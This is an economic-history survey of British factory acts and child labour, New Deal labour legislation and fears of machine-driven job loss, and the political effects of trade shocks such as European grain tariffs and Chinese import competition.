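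Relays were harder to stop. In an honest relay, three children each worked eight hours and together did the work of two who worked twelve. Dishonest relays exploited a gap in the Act of 1833. The Act limited young people to twelve hours of work and required an hour and a half for meals, but allowed these at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. That fifteen-hour span left an hour and a half over. Owners sent workers out in turn and staggered their meals so that the mill could run for all fifteen hours. An inspector who found a boy at work late in the evening could not tell whether he had rested earlier.

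Leonard Horner, a factory inspector, told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that about nine-tenths of mills probably obeyed the twelve-hour limit for young people. The eight-hour limit for children was much harder to police. Rival owners could see lights in a mill window after hours, but they could not tell how long a particular child had been inside.

The Act of 1847 gave owners more reason to use relays, because ten hours of work and the usual meal breaks left three and a half hours of the permitted span unused. *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters* (Gash, 1973) reports that the evasion led to renewed agitation and several test cases in 1849 and 1850. Parliament then narrowed the span to twelve hours, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. With an hour and a half for meals, this left the ten and a half hours of work that the new Act allowed. An inspector only had to check whether women or young people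 were at work after 6 p.m. In return, their maximum week rose from 58 hours to 60, a small concession for a limit that owners could not easily evade.

### Why the law began with children

Daniel Defoe and other eighteenth-century writers admired districts where five-year-olds earned their own living. Doctors helped change this attitude. When fever broke out at a cotton works in Radcliffe in 1784, local magistrates asked Thomas Percival and other Manchester doctors to investigate. The doctors could not find the fever's origin, but they concluded that crowding and long hours had made it worse. They recommended shorter hours for everyone and called them essential for children under fourteen. The magistrates then resolved not to let parishes apprentice children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. Another doctor, John Ferriar, appealed to the self-interest of the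 rich by warning that they could catch the fevers of the poor.

Focusing on children also let campaigners avoid an argument about freedom. Opponents of regulation held that adults could bargain over their own hours, but that argument did not cover children, who could not bargain for themselves and whose parents often needed their wages. Campaigners expected the commission of 1833 to side with the owners, but it too decided that factory children were not "free agents" and that Parliament should intervene. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire Tory who also opposed West Indian slavery, had made the point more vividly in 1830, when he began writing to newspapers about "Yorkshire slavery".

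In 1832 the *Manchester and Salford Advertiser* explained that the promoters of a ten-hour bill had confined it to young people to get round economists' objections to restricting free labour. The paper added that the bill would limit adult hours too, since a spinner could not work without his young assistants, the piecers.

The 1833 Act spoiled this plan by letting owners use two sets of children in one long day. Workers then asked Parliament to limit the engines' running hours, and when they made no progress they sought limits on women's hours instead. Parliament had banned women from underground mining in 1842, after a report described them crawling through tunnels harnessed to coal trucks. Two years later it limited women's hours in the mills. By then few MPs can have thought the question concerned only women and children. Milner Gibson told the Commons in 1844 that preventing them from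 working more than ten hours would in effect stop the engines after ten hours.

### What the allies wanted

Edward Tufnell, who collected evidence for the commission of 1833, reported that none of the ten-hour supporters he questioned cared about humanity. He blamed any cruelty to piecers on the spinners, who complained of it the loudest. Tufnell was not impartial. Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, compared an unnamed firm's accounts in his report with business archives and found that they came from the private ledgers of Robert Hyde Greg, a leading opponent of the bill.

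But the workers' own statements support part of what Tufnell said. A public meeting in Leeds in 1831 resolved that shorter hours for the young would bring unemployed men into work. By 1837 the workers' committees wanted a uniform ten-hour day, even though it would have raised the youngest children's hours from eight to ten. Ashley was reluctant to accept this, which was partly why he gave up his bill that year. This disagreement is better evidence of motive than any speech, because it shows what each side would give up when children's and adults' interests conflicted.

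Spinners' concern for children may have been sincere, since many had started in the mills as children. But most piecers were not the spinners' own sons and daughters. Galbi (1994) analysed mill rosters in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* and found that only 141 of the 1,083 piecers who worked for male spinners in 1818 and 1819 shared the spinner's surname. Male workers also worried about competition from women. In 1841 a deputation from the West Riding asked ministers to gradually remove all women from factories. Fraser's objection that social protection often served the male breadwinner fits this case.

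Tory landowners quarrelled with manufacturers over the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain prices high. Manufacturers pointed to hungry farm labourers, and landowners replied with stories about factory children. Ertürk (2019), in *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*, quotes Karl Marx's view that the Tories helped pass the ten-hour bill because they were "panting for revenge" after Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846.

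Revenge can't be the whole explanation. A Tory government had opposed the ten-hour day in 1844, when the Commons accepted it by nine votes and then rejected it by three. Ashley resigned his seat in 1846 because he had come to favour free trade, and by then leading Whigs such as Lord John Russell and Lord Palmerston supported the ten-hour day. *The Times* suggested that the bill succeeded in 1847 because trade was bad. Owners could not keep their mills running for ten hours, so they could hardly claim that the country needed twelve.

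The religious campaigners came from several churches. Oastler was an Anglican, and Michael Sadler, who led the campaign in Parliament before Ashley, was a Wesleyan. The Reverend G. S. Bull organised workers in Yorkshire. Many bishops attended the Lords in 1847 to support the bill, and Ashley wrote in his diary that their support would help win the hearts of manufacturing workers to "Bishops and Lords". This motive was political as well as charitable, at a time when the Chartists were demanding votes for working men.

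Mill owners were on both sides. John Wood, a Yorkshire manufacturer, had persuaded Oastler to take up the cause. John Fielden, who steered the Ten Hours Act through the Commons, owned mills around Todmorden, where power looms had displaced hand weavers and provoked riots in 1826. They were opposed by Greg and the brothers Henry and Edmund Ashworth, who had spent heavily on workers' housing and struggled to find labour.

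The two sides argued about costs. Greg told the commission of 1833 that a ten-hour day would cut his mill's yearly output by 17 per cent, from 880,000 pounds of yarn to 727,000, but reduce its costs, apart from raw cotton, by only 5 per cent, from £13,401 to £12,730. This implies that about 71 per cent of those costs were fixed, meaning that they did not change with output. Toms and Shepherd show that Greg counted some variable expenses as fixed, chose a poor year and left out more profitable mills that his family owned. The economist Nassau Senior went further, claiming that all the profit came from the last hour of the day, which would require every cost to be fixed.

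In the 1840s William Kenworthy, a Blackburn mill owner, published his own calculations, and Fielden used them in Parliament. Toms and Shepherd think such figures helped the reformers because they came from inside the industry. Sympathetic MPs could use them to answer Greg, although it is hard to show that the figures changed many votes.

### Did large mills want to hurt small ones?

The economist Howard Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that large textile manufacturers wanted the Act of 1833 because it would raise their rivals' costs. Big mills mostly used steam. Smaller, water-powered mills employed more children and lost time to droughts and floods, then worked long hours to make it up. A limit on children's hours would therefore hurt the smaller mills more, reduce their output and let the steam mills sell at higher prices.

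Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* links this argument to the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists supported bans on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans removed their legal competitors. Moral campaigners and self-interested firms can back the same rule without sharing a motive or even talking to each other. The campaigners supply a public reason for the rule, and the firms supply money, expertise or votes. Workers can also act as bootleggers, as the spinners did when they hoped limits on piecers would shorten their own day.

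There is good evidence that some owners thought as Marvel describes. In 1831 larger manufacturers got Parliament to put the burden of proof on mills that ran at night, so that smaller neighbours could not undercut them. The same year, owners of water-powered woollen mills complained that fixed hours would ruin them. Marvel also found that prosecutions under the 1833 Act fell disproportionately on smaller mills, but he was not certain whether this was because large mills had influence or because small ones committed more offences.

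Mill owners did not divide between steam and water as neatly as Marvel's argument requires. Greg's mill at Quarry Bank used water, as Marvel would expect, but another prominent opponent, Holland Hoole, ran a steam-powered mill in Manchester. The opponents included Anglican Tories as well as Whig Dissenters. An owner could also support a strict, equal twelve-hour limit and still oppose a ten-hour one. Marvel's explanation works best for the inspectors and the timing of the 1833 Act. It explains the Ten Hours Act much less well, because that Act also restricted large steam mills.

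Galbi's statistical analysis weakens Marvel's case but does not refute it. Using data on 63 English towns in 1838, Galbi finds little evidence that the source of power affected the mix of children, women and men in cotton mills, after allowing for the size of the local industry and other factors. But by then inspectors had been enforcing the Act for two or three years. If it had forced water mills to dismiss young children, the difference between water and steam mills would already have shrunk. Galbi also counts everyone under sixteen as a child, whereas the strictest limit applied below thirteen. Nardinelli's figures from 1835, before enforcement, suggest that the proportion of children was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water mills, although they come from individual districts and factories.

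### Was child labour already disappearing?

If mills were already replacing children with adults, the Acts may only have followed that change. Nardinelli attributes the decline in child labour to steam power, higher family incomes and Roberts's self-acting mule. Galbi accepts that it happened but doubts these causes. The self-acting mule became important only in the late 1830s, and historians dispute whether working families had grown richer by then.

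Galbi's own explanation is that the first mills had to rely on children because few adults knew factory work. Those children grew up to become trained adult workers. In an 1833 survey, 84 per cent of the mill managers who gave an opinion preferred workers who had started in "infancy". Towns with larger cotton industries, and so more former child workers, employed fewer children relative to men. This relationship predicts about 40 per cent of the fall in the ratio of children to men in Manchester between 1818 and 1838, and half of that in Stockport.

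The decline is well documented. In Manchester, the proportion of cotton workers under eighteen fell from 47 per cent in 1816 to 39 per cent in 1835. In Preston it fell from 65 to 47 per cent. But the industry was growing quickly. At Galbi's growth rate for Manchester of 4.9 per cent a year, the number of young workers would roughly have doubled while their share declined. A reformer who saw more children entering the mills each year was seeing a real problem. Most of the Acts also regulated how long each child worked, which the share of young workers does not measure.

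The youngest workers are also an exception to the slow decline. Tuttle reports from the inspectors' returns that children under thirteen fell from 13.4 per cent of mill workers in 1835 to 4.7 per cent in 1838. The special limit on hours began to apply to twelve-year-olds in 1836. Some of the recorded fall must be false, because owners and parents now had a reason to pass off a twelve-year-old as thirteen. Even so, the law explains such a sudden change better than the slow training of adults or the spread of steam does.

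### Did mill owners need to be restrained together?

Ertürk starts from a problem that no owner could solve alone. Exhausted and sickly workers were bad for the industry in the long run, but an owner who cut hours while his rivals did not would lose business to them. In 1831 the Leeds doctor C. T. Thackrah described how this worked. One manufacturer with urgent orders took five minutes off the dinner break, other owners copied him, and the cut grew to ten minutes. Soon no single master could restore the old hours without a loss.

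In Ertürk's model, each owner does best by breaking the limit while others keep it, although all of them would do better if everyone kept it than if no one did. If breaking the limit is worth *a*, and an owner who breaks it faces a penalty *t* with probability *p*, he can expect only *a − pt*. Once this is low enough and enough other owners obey, he does better by obeying. Ertürk argues that organised workers made punishment more likely, which helped because the state was weak. There is some evidence of private enforcement in this period. People at a meeting in Manchester in 1832 were told that no one would have obeyed the Act of 1831 without an association that prosecuted offenders.

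Moos (2021), in *The political economy of state regulation*, builds on Polanyi to make a related argument that overwork threatened workers' health, the established roles of men and women, and political order, and that competing firms and households could not stop it alone. An earlier working paper, *The Political Economy of State Regulation* (Moos 2017), stresses unpaid housework. Employers did not pay for the cooking, nursing and child-rearing that kept their workers alive, so they had no reason to leave women enough time for that work. This helps explain why the law moved from children to women, which Marvel's argument and the decline in child labour do not explain.

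These arguments rest mainly on theory and on a reading of Marx. They explain why regulation could benefit employers better than they explain why Parliament passed it. The Ashworths' mills stood idle for lack of workers in 1834 and 1835, so the family ought to have valued a healthy workforce. Instead, the Ashworths and Greg brought in poor families from the south and kept opposing the Acts. Galbi estimates that between 36 and 58 per cent of thirteen-year-old boys in Manchester's cotton mills left the industry by eighteen, so much of the burden of their poor health would have fallen on other trades, families and the parish. This is a reason for the state to regulate, but it weakens mill owners' motive for seeking regulation.

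### After the ten-hour day

The ruin that Greg and Senior predicted did not happen. Britain's cotton industry continued to grow through the 1850s, until the American Civil War cut off much of its raw material. This growth disproves the claim that all profit depended on the last hour, but it does not show that shorter hours cost nothing. The Act took effect in 1848, after a severe slump, so the recovery would have raised output under almost any law.

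Owen's experience in his own mill suggests how owners could limit their losses. After he cut the working day by an hour, to 10¾ hours, output rose every month, and he expected to be making yarn as cheaply as before by the end of the year. He credited more attentive workers, who broke fewer threads and wasted less time when starting and stopping. One enthusiastic owner's testimony is weak evidence for a whole industry, but Horner also became convinced that long hours damaged productivity.

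In census figures that Tuttle reproduces, the number of women and girls over fifteen working in textiles and dyeing fell from 780,900 in 1851 to 739,300 in 1861, and to 699,900 by 1881. This decline cannot be blamed on the ten-hour day, because the figures begin three years after it took effect and include handworkers, whom machines were still displacing.

Mills also continued to employ children under thirteen, whose share of the workforce rose from 4.6 per cent in 1850 to 10.4 per cent in 1869. The half-time system probably contributed to the rise, because it let owners legally employ one set of children in the morning and another in the afternoon.

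## Economic crisis and New Deal labour law

The United States passed three major labour laws in five years, whereas Britain had taken almost half a century to move from protecting pauper apprentices to enforcing a ten-hour day. The American laws followed a slump that had left about a quarter of workers without jobs by early 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt took office that March and called his programme of relief and reform the New Deal. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 had each industry write its own rules on pay, hours and competition. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, or Wagner Act, gave workers an enforceable right to form unions, and the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage. Many Americans blamed machines for unemployment, but the Wagner Act and the Fair Labor Standards Act, the two laws that lasted, did not limit the use of machines.

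### What each law did

The Recovery Act suspended the antitrust laws for industries that adopted a "code of fair competition". A trade association usually drafted the code, officials held a hearing, and the president approved it. According to a summary by the International Labour Office, codes had to cover collective bargaining, maximum hours and minimum wages. Otherwise they varied widely. In *Deconstructing the Monolith* (2019), the economist Jason Taylor describes a two-page code for yarn makers that set a forty-hour week and a minimum wage of 32.5 cents an hour, and did not regulate trade. The twenty-four-page cement code shared out business among firms and made them announce price changes five days in advance.

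The government approved 557 codes between July 1933 and March 1935. Taylor estimates that about half of the twenty million workers outside farming were in an industry with a code by December 1933. Every code banned employing children under sixteen.

Enforcement relied heavily on shame. Firms that complied could display a Blue Eagle emblem, and Roosevelt asked consumers to look for it. A. N. Smith, who owned a lumber company in Louisiana, admitted that he paid less than the minimum wage. In June 1934 the National Recovery Administration (NRA), which ran the codes, ordered him to stop displaying the emblem, although he had never displayed it. Its lawyers dropped the case in April 1935. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An anatomy of a cartel*, argue that firms obeyed at first because they overestimated the chance of punishment, and stopped when they learned that it was less likely than they had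 thought. Ertürk's model of the British mills would predict the same result.

Section 7(a) of the Recovery Act gave workers the right to organise and bargain collectively, but it did not compel employers to recognise a union. Many employers set up company unions, which management controlled. Membership of these unions roughly doubled, from 1.3 million in 1932 to at least 2.5 million in 1934, according to the labour writer Kim Moody in *Worker insurgency and the New Deal*. Independent unions gained only 38,000 members over the same period.

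Senator Robert Wagner of New York wrote his 1935 Act to close this gap. It outlawed company unions and created a National Labor Relations Board, which could order employers to bargain with the union most of their workers had chosen and to reinstate anyone sacked for organising. The Act also expressly protected the right to strike. It left wages and hours to bargaining.

The Fair Labor Standards Act fixed some of these terms by statute. The minimum wage started at 25 cents an hour. Employers had to pay time and a half for work beyond 44 hours a week, a threshold that fell to 40 by 1940. The Act also barred goods made with child labour from interstate trade. Employers could still have adults work unlimited hours if they paid the overtime rate.

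Each law gave power to a different group. Owners wrote most of the codes and could use them to keep prices up. The Wagner Act stopped employers from blocking a union but left the outcome of bargaining to the strength of the two sides, so it was most useful to workers who could organise. A minimum wage also helps people without a union, though inflation erodes it unless Congress raises it. Payments to people who had lost their jobs came from a separate law, the Social Security Act of 1935, through unemployment insurance.

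### Machines and the thirty-hour week

Americans were worrying about machines well before the crash of October 1929. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints a 1927 text whose writer asked whether machinery was "giving us a permanent jobless class" and thought that limits on immigration had prevented something worse. History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* points out that a *New York Times* reporter also blamed machines for unemployment in the 1920s, even though only 4.2 per cent of workers were unemployed. *The New Republic* (1927) complained that nobody knew what happened to the victims of machines, because the country had no reliable unemployment figures. The country also had no national unemployment insurance.

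The Depression turned these fears into a national debate, which Amy Sue Bix traces through the following decades in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000). Some people called for a "science holiday", according to the American Historical Association. Union leaders did not want one. William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor (AFL), told a congressional hearing in about 1930 that 100 machines in the shoe industry had replaced 25,000 men. But when a congressman asked whether he would suppress such inventions, Green replied, "Certainly not", according to the hearing record, *Unemployment in the United States*. Another congressman suggested delaying new machines until the displaced men could find other work. Green said labour had not asked for that.

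The AFL wanted to share out the remaining work instead. It drafted a bill that Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced in 1932. The bill would have banned interstate trade in the products of any establishment where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. Black hoped this would create six million jobs. The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 30 on 6 April 1933, but it stalled in the House, according to the encyclopedia entry *Thirty-Hour Week*.

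Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, at first thought Black's thirty-hour bill was an attempt to apply the theories of the Technocrats, who wanted engineers to run the economy. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), she recalls trying to talk Black out of it. According to another encyclopedia entry, *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*, the Senate vote pushed the administration to draft a broader bill, which became the Recovery Act. The Act's codes were much looser than Black's bill. In the first 57 that Taylor examined, the longest permitted week ranged from 35 to 56 hours.

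Black tried again in 1935 with a bill that would also have attached conditions to government purchases and loans, according to the minority report in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Thirty-Hour Work Week* (1935). That August the Senate voted 61 to 23 against replacing the text of another bill with the thirty-hour week (Voteview). This vote isn't strictly comparable with the 1933 vote, because senators may have preferred the bill they already had. Still, support had clearly fallen a long way since 1933, and Congress left the thirty-hour week out of the Fair Labor Standards Act.

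### Codes that limited machines

Some codes did restrict machinery, though not because it displaced workers. The steel code barred firms from starting to build new blast furnaces or new open-hearth or Bessemer steel capacity, because the industry already had far more capacity than it could use. Taylor cites a count of 32 codes, about one in seventeen, that limited new productive capacity. The index to the Senate Finance Committee's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* (1935) lists limits on new machinery in trades as different as air transport, alloy castings, glassware and asphalt roofing.

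The cotton textile code limited mills to running their existing productive machinery for two forty-hour shifts a week. In early 1934 the NRA added temporary limits for particular branches, including carded yarn and wide bed sheeting, according to the government's *Codes of Fair Competition*. Limits on machines mattered more than the number of codes suggests, because cotton employed about 400,000 workers and steel about 272,000. But together the two industries employed only about 3 per cent of workers outside farming.

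Owners wanted these limits to stop overproduction and falling prices. Taylor (2007) compared monthly output in 66 industries and found that codes with limits on new capacity, production quotas or compulsory data reporting were most successful at reducing output. A mill that makes less cloth usually needs less labour, so cutting output was a poor way to protect jobs. Restrictions on technology can evidently come from the firms that own it, for reasons that have little to do with displaced workers.

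The limits on machines did not last. Firms increasingly ignored the codes in 1934, and the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act in May 1935. Some industries kept to their codes voluntarily for a while, but no later New Deal labour law revived the limits. In the wider debate, according to a history quoted by EconoSpeak (2014), economists from 1933 to 1940 generally expected flexible prices to bring displaced workers back into jobs. Followers of John Maynard Keynes then argued that nothing in the economy guaranteed this. Full employment in the Second World War, and new confidence that governments could maintain it, ended the debate.

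### Why Congress passed the Wagner Act

In *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation*, the political scientist Michael Goldfield (1989) attributes New Deal labour law to strikes and radical organisers. He thinks they limited politicians' choices. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold answered him in *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy* (Skocpol, Finegold and Goldfield, 1990). They credit the liberal Democrats who gained strength in the 1934 election and the Recovery Act's failure to revive the economy. Goldfield replied that protest had influenced the election, and that the Wagner Act was already certain to pass before the Court struck down the Recovery Act. They disagree about whether workers' power or officials' initiative mattered more, and much of the disagreement is about the timing of events.

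| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February to June 1933 | The number of workers going on strike each month rises sevenfold |
| June 1933 | The Recovery Act becomes law, with Section 7(a) |
| Summer 1934 | The strike wave peaks, and Wagner's first bill fails |
| November 1934 | Democrats gain seats in both houses of Congress |
| 16 May 1935 | The Senate passes Wagner's second bill by 63 votes to 12 |
| 27 May 1935 | The Supreme Court strikes down the Recovery Act |
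| 5 July 1935 | Roosevelt signs the Wagner Act |
| 12 April 1937 | The Supreme Court upholds the Wagner Act |

Goldfield is right that the Court's ruling on the Recovery Act cannot explain the Senate's vote, which came eleven days earlier. But this barely weakens Skocpol and Finegold's argument, because the Recovery Act had been failing for a year by then. In February 1935 the Senate Finance Committee had already backed an inquiry into complaints about how the NRA ran the codes (*Investigation of National Recovery Administration*, 1935). The ruling may still have sped the bill through the House, because it left the government without a labour policy.

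The timing of the strikes is also a problem for Goldfield's account. About 1.5 million workers went on strike in 1934, when Wagner's bill failed, and about 1.1 million in 1935, when it passed. The sociologist Eric Blanc, in *Revisiting the Wagner Act & its Causes*, considers this one of the most serious problems with the account. Congress did not simply give way when strikes were at their height, though the strikes of summer 1934 could have had a delayed effect by influencing the November election. Blanc replies that Goldfield offers no evidence that protest, rather than the Depression itself, swayed voters.

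Blanc's comparison with 1919 is more damaging. More than four million workers went on strike that year. Even on low estimates, the Socialist and Communist parties together had about 97,000 members, compared with 45,000 in 1934. The government responded with repression, and the unions lost. Something other than militancy must have changed by 1935, and the most obvious candidate is who held office. State governments also made a difference in 1934. Truck drivers in Minneapolis won under a governor who wanted union votes, while southern textile workers faced hostile state governments and lost a strike in which at least fourteen of them died.

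Moody defends the importance of strikes against Blanc, who thinks Section 7(a) of the Recovery Act did much to encourage them. More than a quarter of a million workers went on strike between February and June 1933, before the section could have had much effect. It therefore cannot have started the strike wave, although it may have helped it grow that summer. Moody attributes much of the growth to a brief economic recovery, and notes that the number of new strikers fell by 71 per cent in October, after production had dropped.

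These figures also weaken one of Blanc's own arguments. He says there had not yet been any strike wave when Wagner threatened in 1933 to withdraw his support for the Recovery Act unless it included union rights, but a small one had begun. Wagner still acted well before the great strikes of 1934, and then spent two years pressing a reluctant president for a stronger law. Blanc suspects that no robust bill would have been ready in 1935 without him. Some members of Congress may also have found it easy to vote for a law that they expected the Supreme Court to overturn.

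Employers contributed more to the Recovery Act than to the Wagner Act. The Recovery Act drew largely on proposals from businessmen such as Gerard Swope of General Electric, but big companies opposed the Wagner Act almost unanimously. When a Communist witness told a Senate hearing that Wagner's proposals favoured big business, Wagner answered that business did "not seem to appreciate it". A combination of strikes, a friendlier Congress, the NRA's failure and Wagner's persistence fits the dates better than any one of them does. But the Wagner Act is a single event, and it is always easier to fit several causes to a single event than to fit one.

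### Demands that were ready before the slump

Much of the New Deal's labour programme predated the Depression. The historian Steve Fraser (1989), in *The 'Labor Question'*, describes a network of union leaders, lawyers and management experts who developed it in the 1920s. In 1928 Morris Cooke, president of a society of management experts, called for collective bargaining by workers organised on a national scale. Fraser even argues that the CIO, the federation that organised whole industries from 1935, "already existed" before the crash, though only as a group of leaders with a plan.

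Union leaders got Section 7(a) into the Recovery Act by borrowing language from a 1932 law. In the oral history from Columbia University Libraries, Perkins recalls that she had planned to offer a wage and hour bill to replace Black's if the administration did not produce the Recovery Act. Congress passed a version of her bill five years later.

A slump can help people win demands they have already formed. It discredits existing policy and brings new politicians to power, who need proposals quickly and adopt those already available. A slump in trade may also have helped the Ten Hours Act pass in 1847. But the proposal for a thirty-hour week was also ready in 1933, and it failed despite support from the AFL and a Senate majority. It lacked the president's support, which suggests that a demand needs allies in office as well as a crisis.

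The process was also slow. Nearly four years passed between the crash and the Recovery Act, and seven and a half before the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act. Neumann and Taylor (2012) write that the Wagner Act had little or no effect before that ruling because most people expected the Court to strike it down.

In February 1937, before the ruling, workers at General Motors occupied their factories and won recognition for their union. The number of workers going on strike across the country rose from about 99,000 that month to 290,000 in March. Union membership grew from 4.2 million in 1936 to 7.2 million in 1937, while fewer than 400,000 workers voted in the Labor Board's elections that year. Moody concludes that strikes rather than the law built the unions. He overstates the case because he wrongly dates the Court's decision to May and so counts strikes in April and May as earlier than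 the ruling, but the General Motors workers did win recognition before it. The law probably mattered more in helping unions keep their members, which they had failed to do after the First World War.

### Southern votes and the Taft-Hartley Act

The Wagner Act excluded farm and domestic workers, who included roughly two-thirds of the Black workforce, and did not ban racial discrimination. Blanc attributes both choices to the need for southern Democrats' votes. Their support may have mattered despite the Senate's 63 to 12 vote, because southerners could also block bills in committee or filibuster them, and a threat to the supply of cheap farm labour would have given them good reason to try. Southern congressmen and AFL leaders also removed a provision that could have allowed bargaining across a whole industry rather than one company at a time.

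The Fair Labor Standards Act also left out farm workers, just as the mechanical cotton picker was about to threaten many of their jobs. Cotton pickers therefore faced mechanisation without a legal minimum wage or a protected right to bargain, both of which factory workers had. According to Old Magazine Articles, a 1937 federal report examined mechanical cotton picking among other new inventions and concluded that inventions "create jobs as well as take them away".

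Opponents of the Wagner Act began to organise once the Court upheld it. Business and the Republicans found allies among AFL leaders, who thought the Labor Board favoured the rival CIO. Many farmers, professionals and non-union workers had also turned against the strikes, and Republicans made large gains in the 1938 elections. Roosevelt replaced some of the Board's members. Attempts to amend the Act in Congress failed, but several states passed laws against union tactics.

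In 1947 Congress turned many of these ideas into national law with the Taft-Hartley Act. It banned secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures a firm that does business with the employer it is fighting. It also ended legal protection for foremen who unionised, barred Communists from union office and let states forbid contracts that required workers to join or pay a union. The reversal was only partial, because most industrial workers kept their right to organise and the Board that enforced it, and the Act did not change the minimum wage or the overtime rate.

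## Trade shocks, robots and whom voters blame

Cheap imports can put people out of work much as machines can, but with imports voters can blame foreigners and ask for a familiar restriction, such as tariffs. Overseas grain disrupted farming across Europe after 1870, and Germany and France responded with tariffs. Chinese imports put many American factory workers out of work after 2001, and President Donald Trump raised tariffs on China in 2018. Industrial robots also seem to have moved votes toward politicians who campaigned against trade and immigration rather than machines.

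### Why Germany and France taxed grain and Britain did not

Railways and steamships made it cheap to carry wheat from the American prairies to Europe. Wheat cost about 58 per cent more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, but about 16 per cent more by 1913, according to Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson. The fall in European grain prices hurt people who owned or farmed grain land and helped people who bought bread.

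In 1879 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced duties on iron and a duty of 10 marks a tonne on wheat and rye. By 1887 the grain duty had reached 50 marks. France charged 30 francs a tonne on wheat from 1885 and 70 from 1894, and its Méline tariff of 1892 also protected many manufactured goods. Britain did not bring back the Corn Laws.

The political scientist Peter Gourevitch compared these choices in 1977 and explained them largely by which allies farmers could find. Prussia's great landowners exported grain and favoured free trade until prices fell. They then allied with the iron and steel makers, who wanted protection from British competitors, and each group supported the other's tariff. In France, farming still employed about half the workforce, the men who worked in it could vote, and many manufacturers also feared imports. In Britain, farming employed only about one worker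 in eight by 1881. British manufacturers depended on exports and wanted cheap bread for their workers, so the landowners had no industrial allies.

Heavy losses were evidently not enough to win protection. O'Rourke's *Economic History and Contemporary Challenges to Globalization* reviews calculations in which falling transport costs hurt British landowners and benefited British workers. The landowners got no tariff, even though they still dominated the House of Lords. Danish farmers also did without a tariff, buying the cheap grain as animal feed and switching to selling butter and bacon.

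Britain faced the question again when German manufactures began to compete with its own. Joseph Chamberlain, the former mayor of Birmingham, campaigned for tariffs from 1903. Voters gave the free-trading Liberals a landslide in 1906, and the party introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and unemployment insurance for some trades in 1911. In *The German Trade Shock and The Rise of the Neo-Welfare State*, Scheve and Serlin (2021) look for the origins of these reforms in German import competition. If they are right, foreign competition led to compensation in Britain, whereas it had led to restriction in Germany and France.

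### How to measure exposure to Chinese imports

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010, mostly because reforms at home had made its factories more productive. Chinese imports hurt some American towns badly and barely affected others, so economists can compare the towns.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measure the exposure of each local labour market, a cluster of counties among which people commute. In simplified notation, the exposure of area *j* is:

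Eⱼ = Σₖ (Lⱼₖ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMₖ / Aₖ)

Here Lⱼₖ is the number of people in area *j* who work in industry *k*, and Lⱼ is the area's total number of workers. ΔMₖ is the growth in American imports from China in that industry. Aₖ is the size of the American market for the industry's goods in 1991, before most of that growth. The formula adds up the import growth in every industry, giving more weight to industries that employ more of the area's workers.

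Suppose Chinese furniture imports rise by $12 billion in a $60 billion market (20 per cent), and Chinese food imports rise by $1 billion in a $500 billion market (0.2 per cent). One town has 4 per cent of its workers in furniture and 10 per cent in food processing. Its exposure to Chinese imports is 0.04 × 20 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 0.82 percentage points. A second town has 14 per cent in food processing and none in furniture, so its exposure is 0.14 × 0.2, or about 0.03 points. The towns depend equally on manufacturing, but only the first faces much competition from Chinese imports. The actual average exposure between 2002 and 2010 was 0.71 points.

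Imports may also rise because Americans are spending more, which creates jobs and hides the losses from import competition. Autor and colleagues therefore use an instrumental variable, the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sold well in all of them at once, the likely reason is that Chinese factories had improved. The results would still be misleading if demand for the same goods had shifted in all the rich countries at once, or if furniture towns were changing politically for some other reason. To limit the second problem, Autor and colleagues control for each area's share of manufacturing, its population and its earlier presidential votes.

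### What the imports did to American politics

The table compares places at the 75th percentile of exposure with places at the 25th, using the estimates with the fullest controls.

| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed place |
|---|---|
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |
| Donations from the most liberal third of donors, 2002–2010 | about +35 per cent |
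| Donations from the most conservative third, 2002–2010 | about +23 per cent |
| Turnout in House elections, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–2010 | −0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 points |

Republicans became much more likely to win exposed House seats without winning more votes overall. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points could decide the result, and lost them in districts that were safe for one party. The separate estimates for these districts are consistent with that explanation, but none is precise. The gain in seats appeared suddenly in 2010, when the Tea Party movement brought many conservatives into Congress, and it lasted through 2016.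 Before 2010, exposure had made no visible difference to which party won.

Moderate Democrats lost the most. By 2016 a more exposed district was about 13 points more likely to have elected a conservative Republican, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Conservative Republicans gained in counties where most adults were non-Hispanic white, while in other counties liberal Democrats became 21.5 points more likely to win by 2016, almost entirely by replacing moderates of their own party. Republicans made a net gain because far more districts were in the majority-white group.

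Autor and colleagues offer two explanations for this split. Lost jobs raise spending on benefits and reduce local tax revenue, so groups may compete harder for public money and turn to the party they trust to defend them. Hard times may also strengthen people's attachment to a racial or national group, which politicians can exploit. The evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, residents of different places drew different conclusions from the same imports, so local job losses do not determine what people blame.

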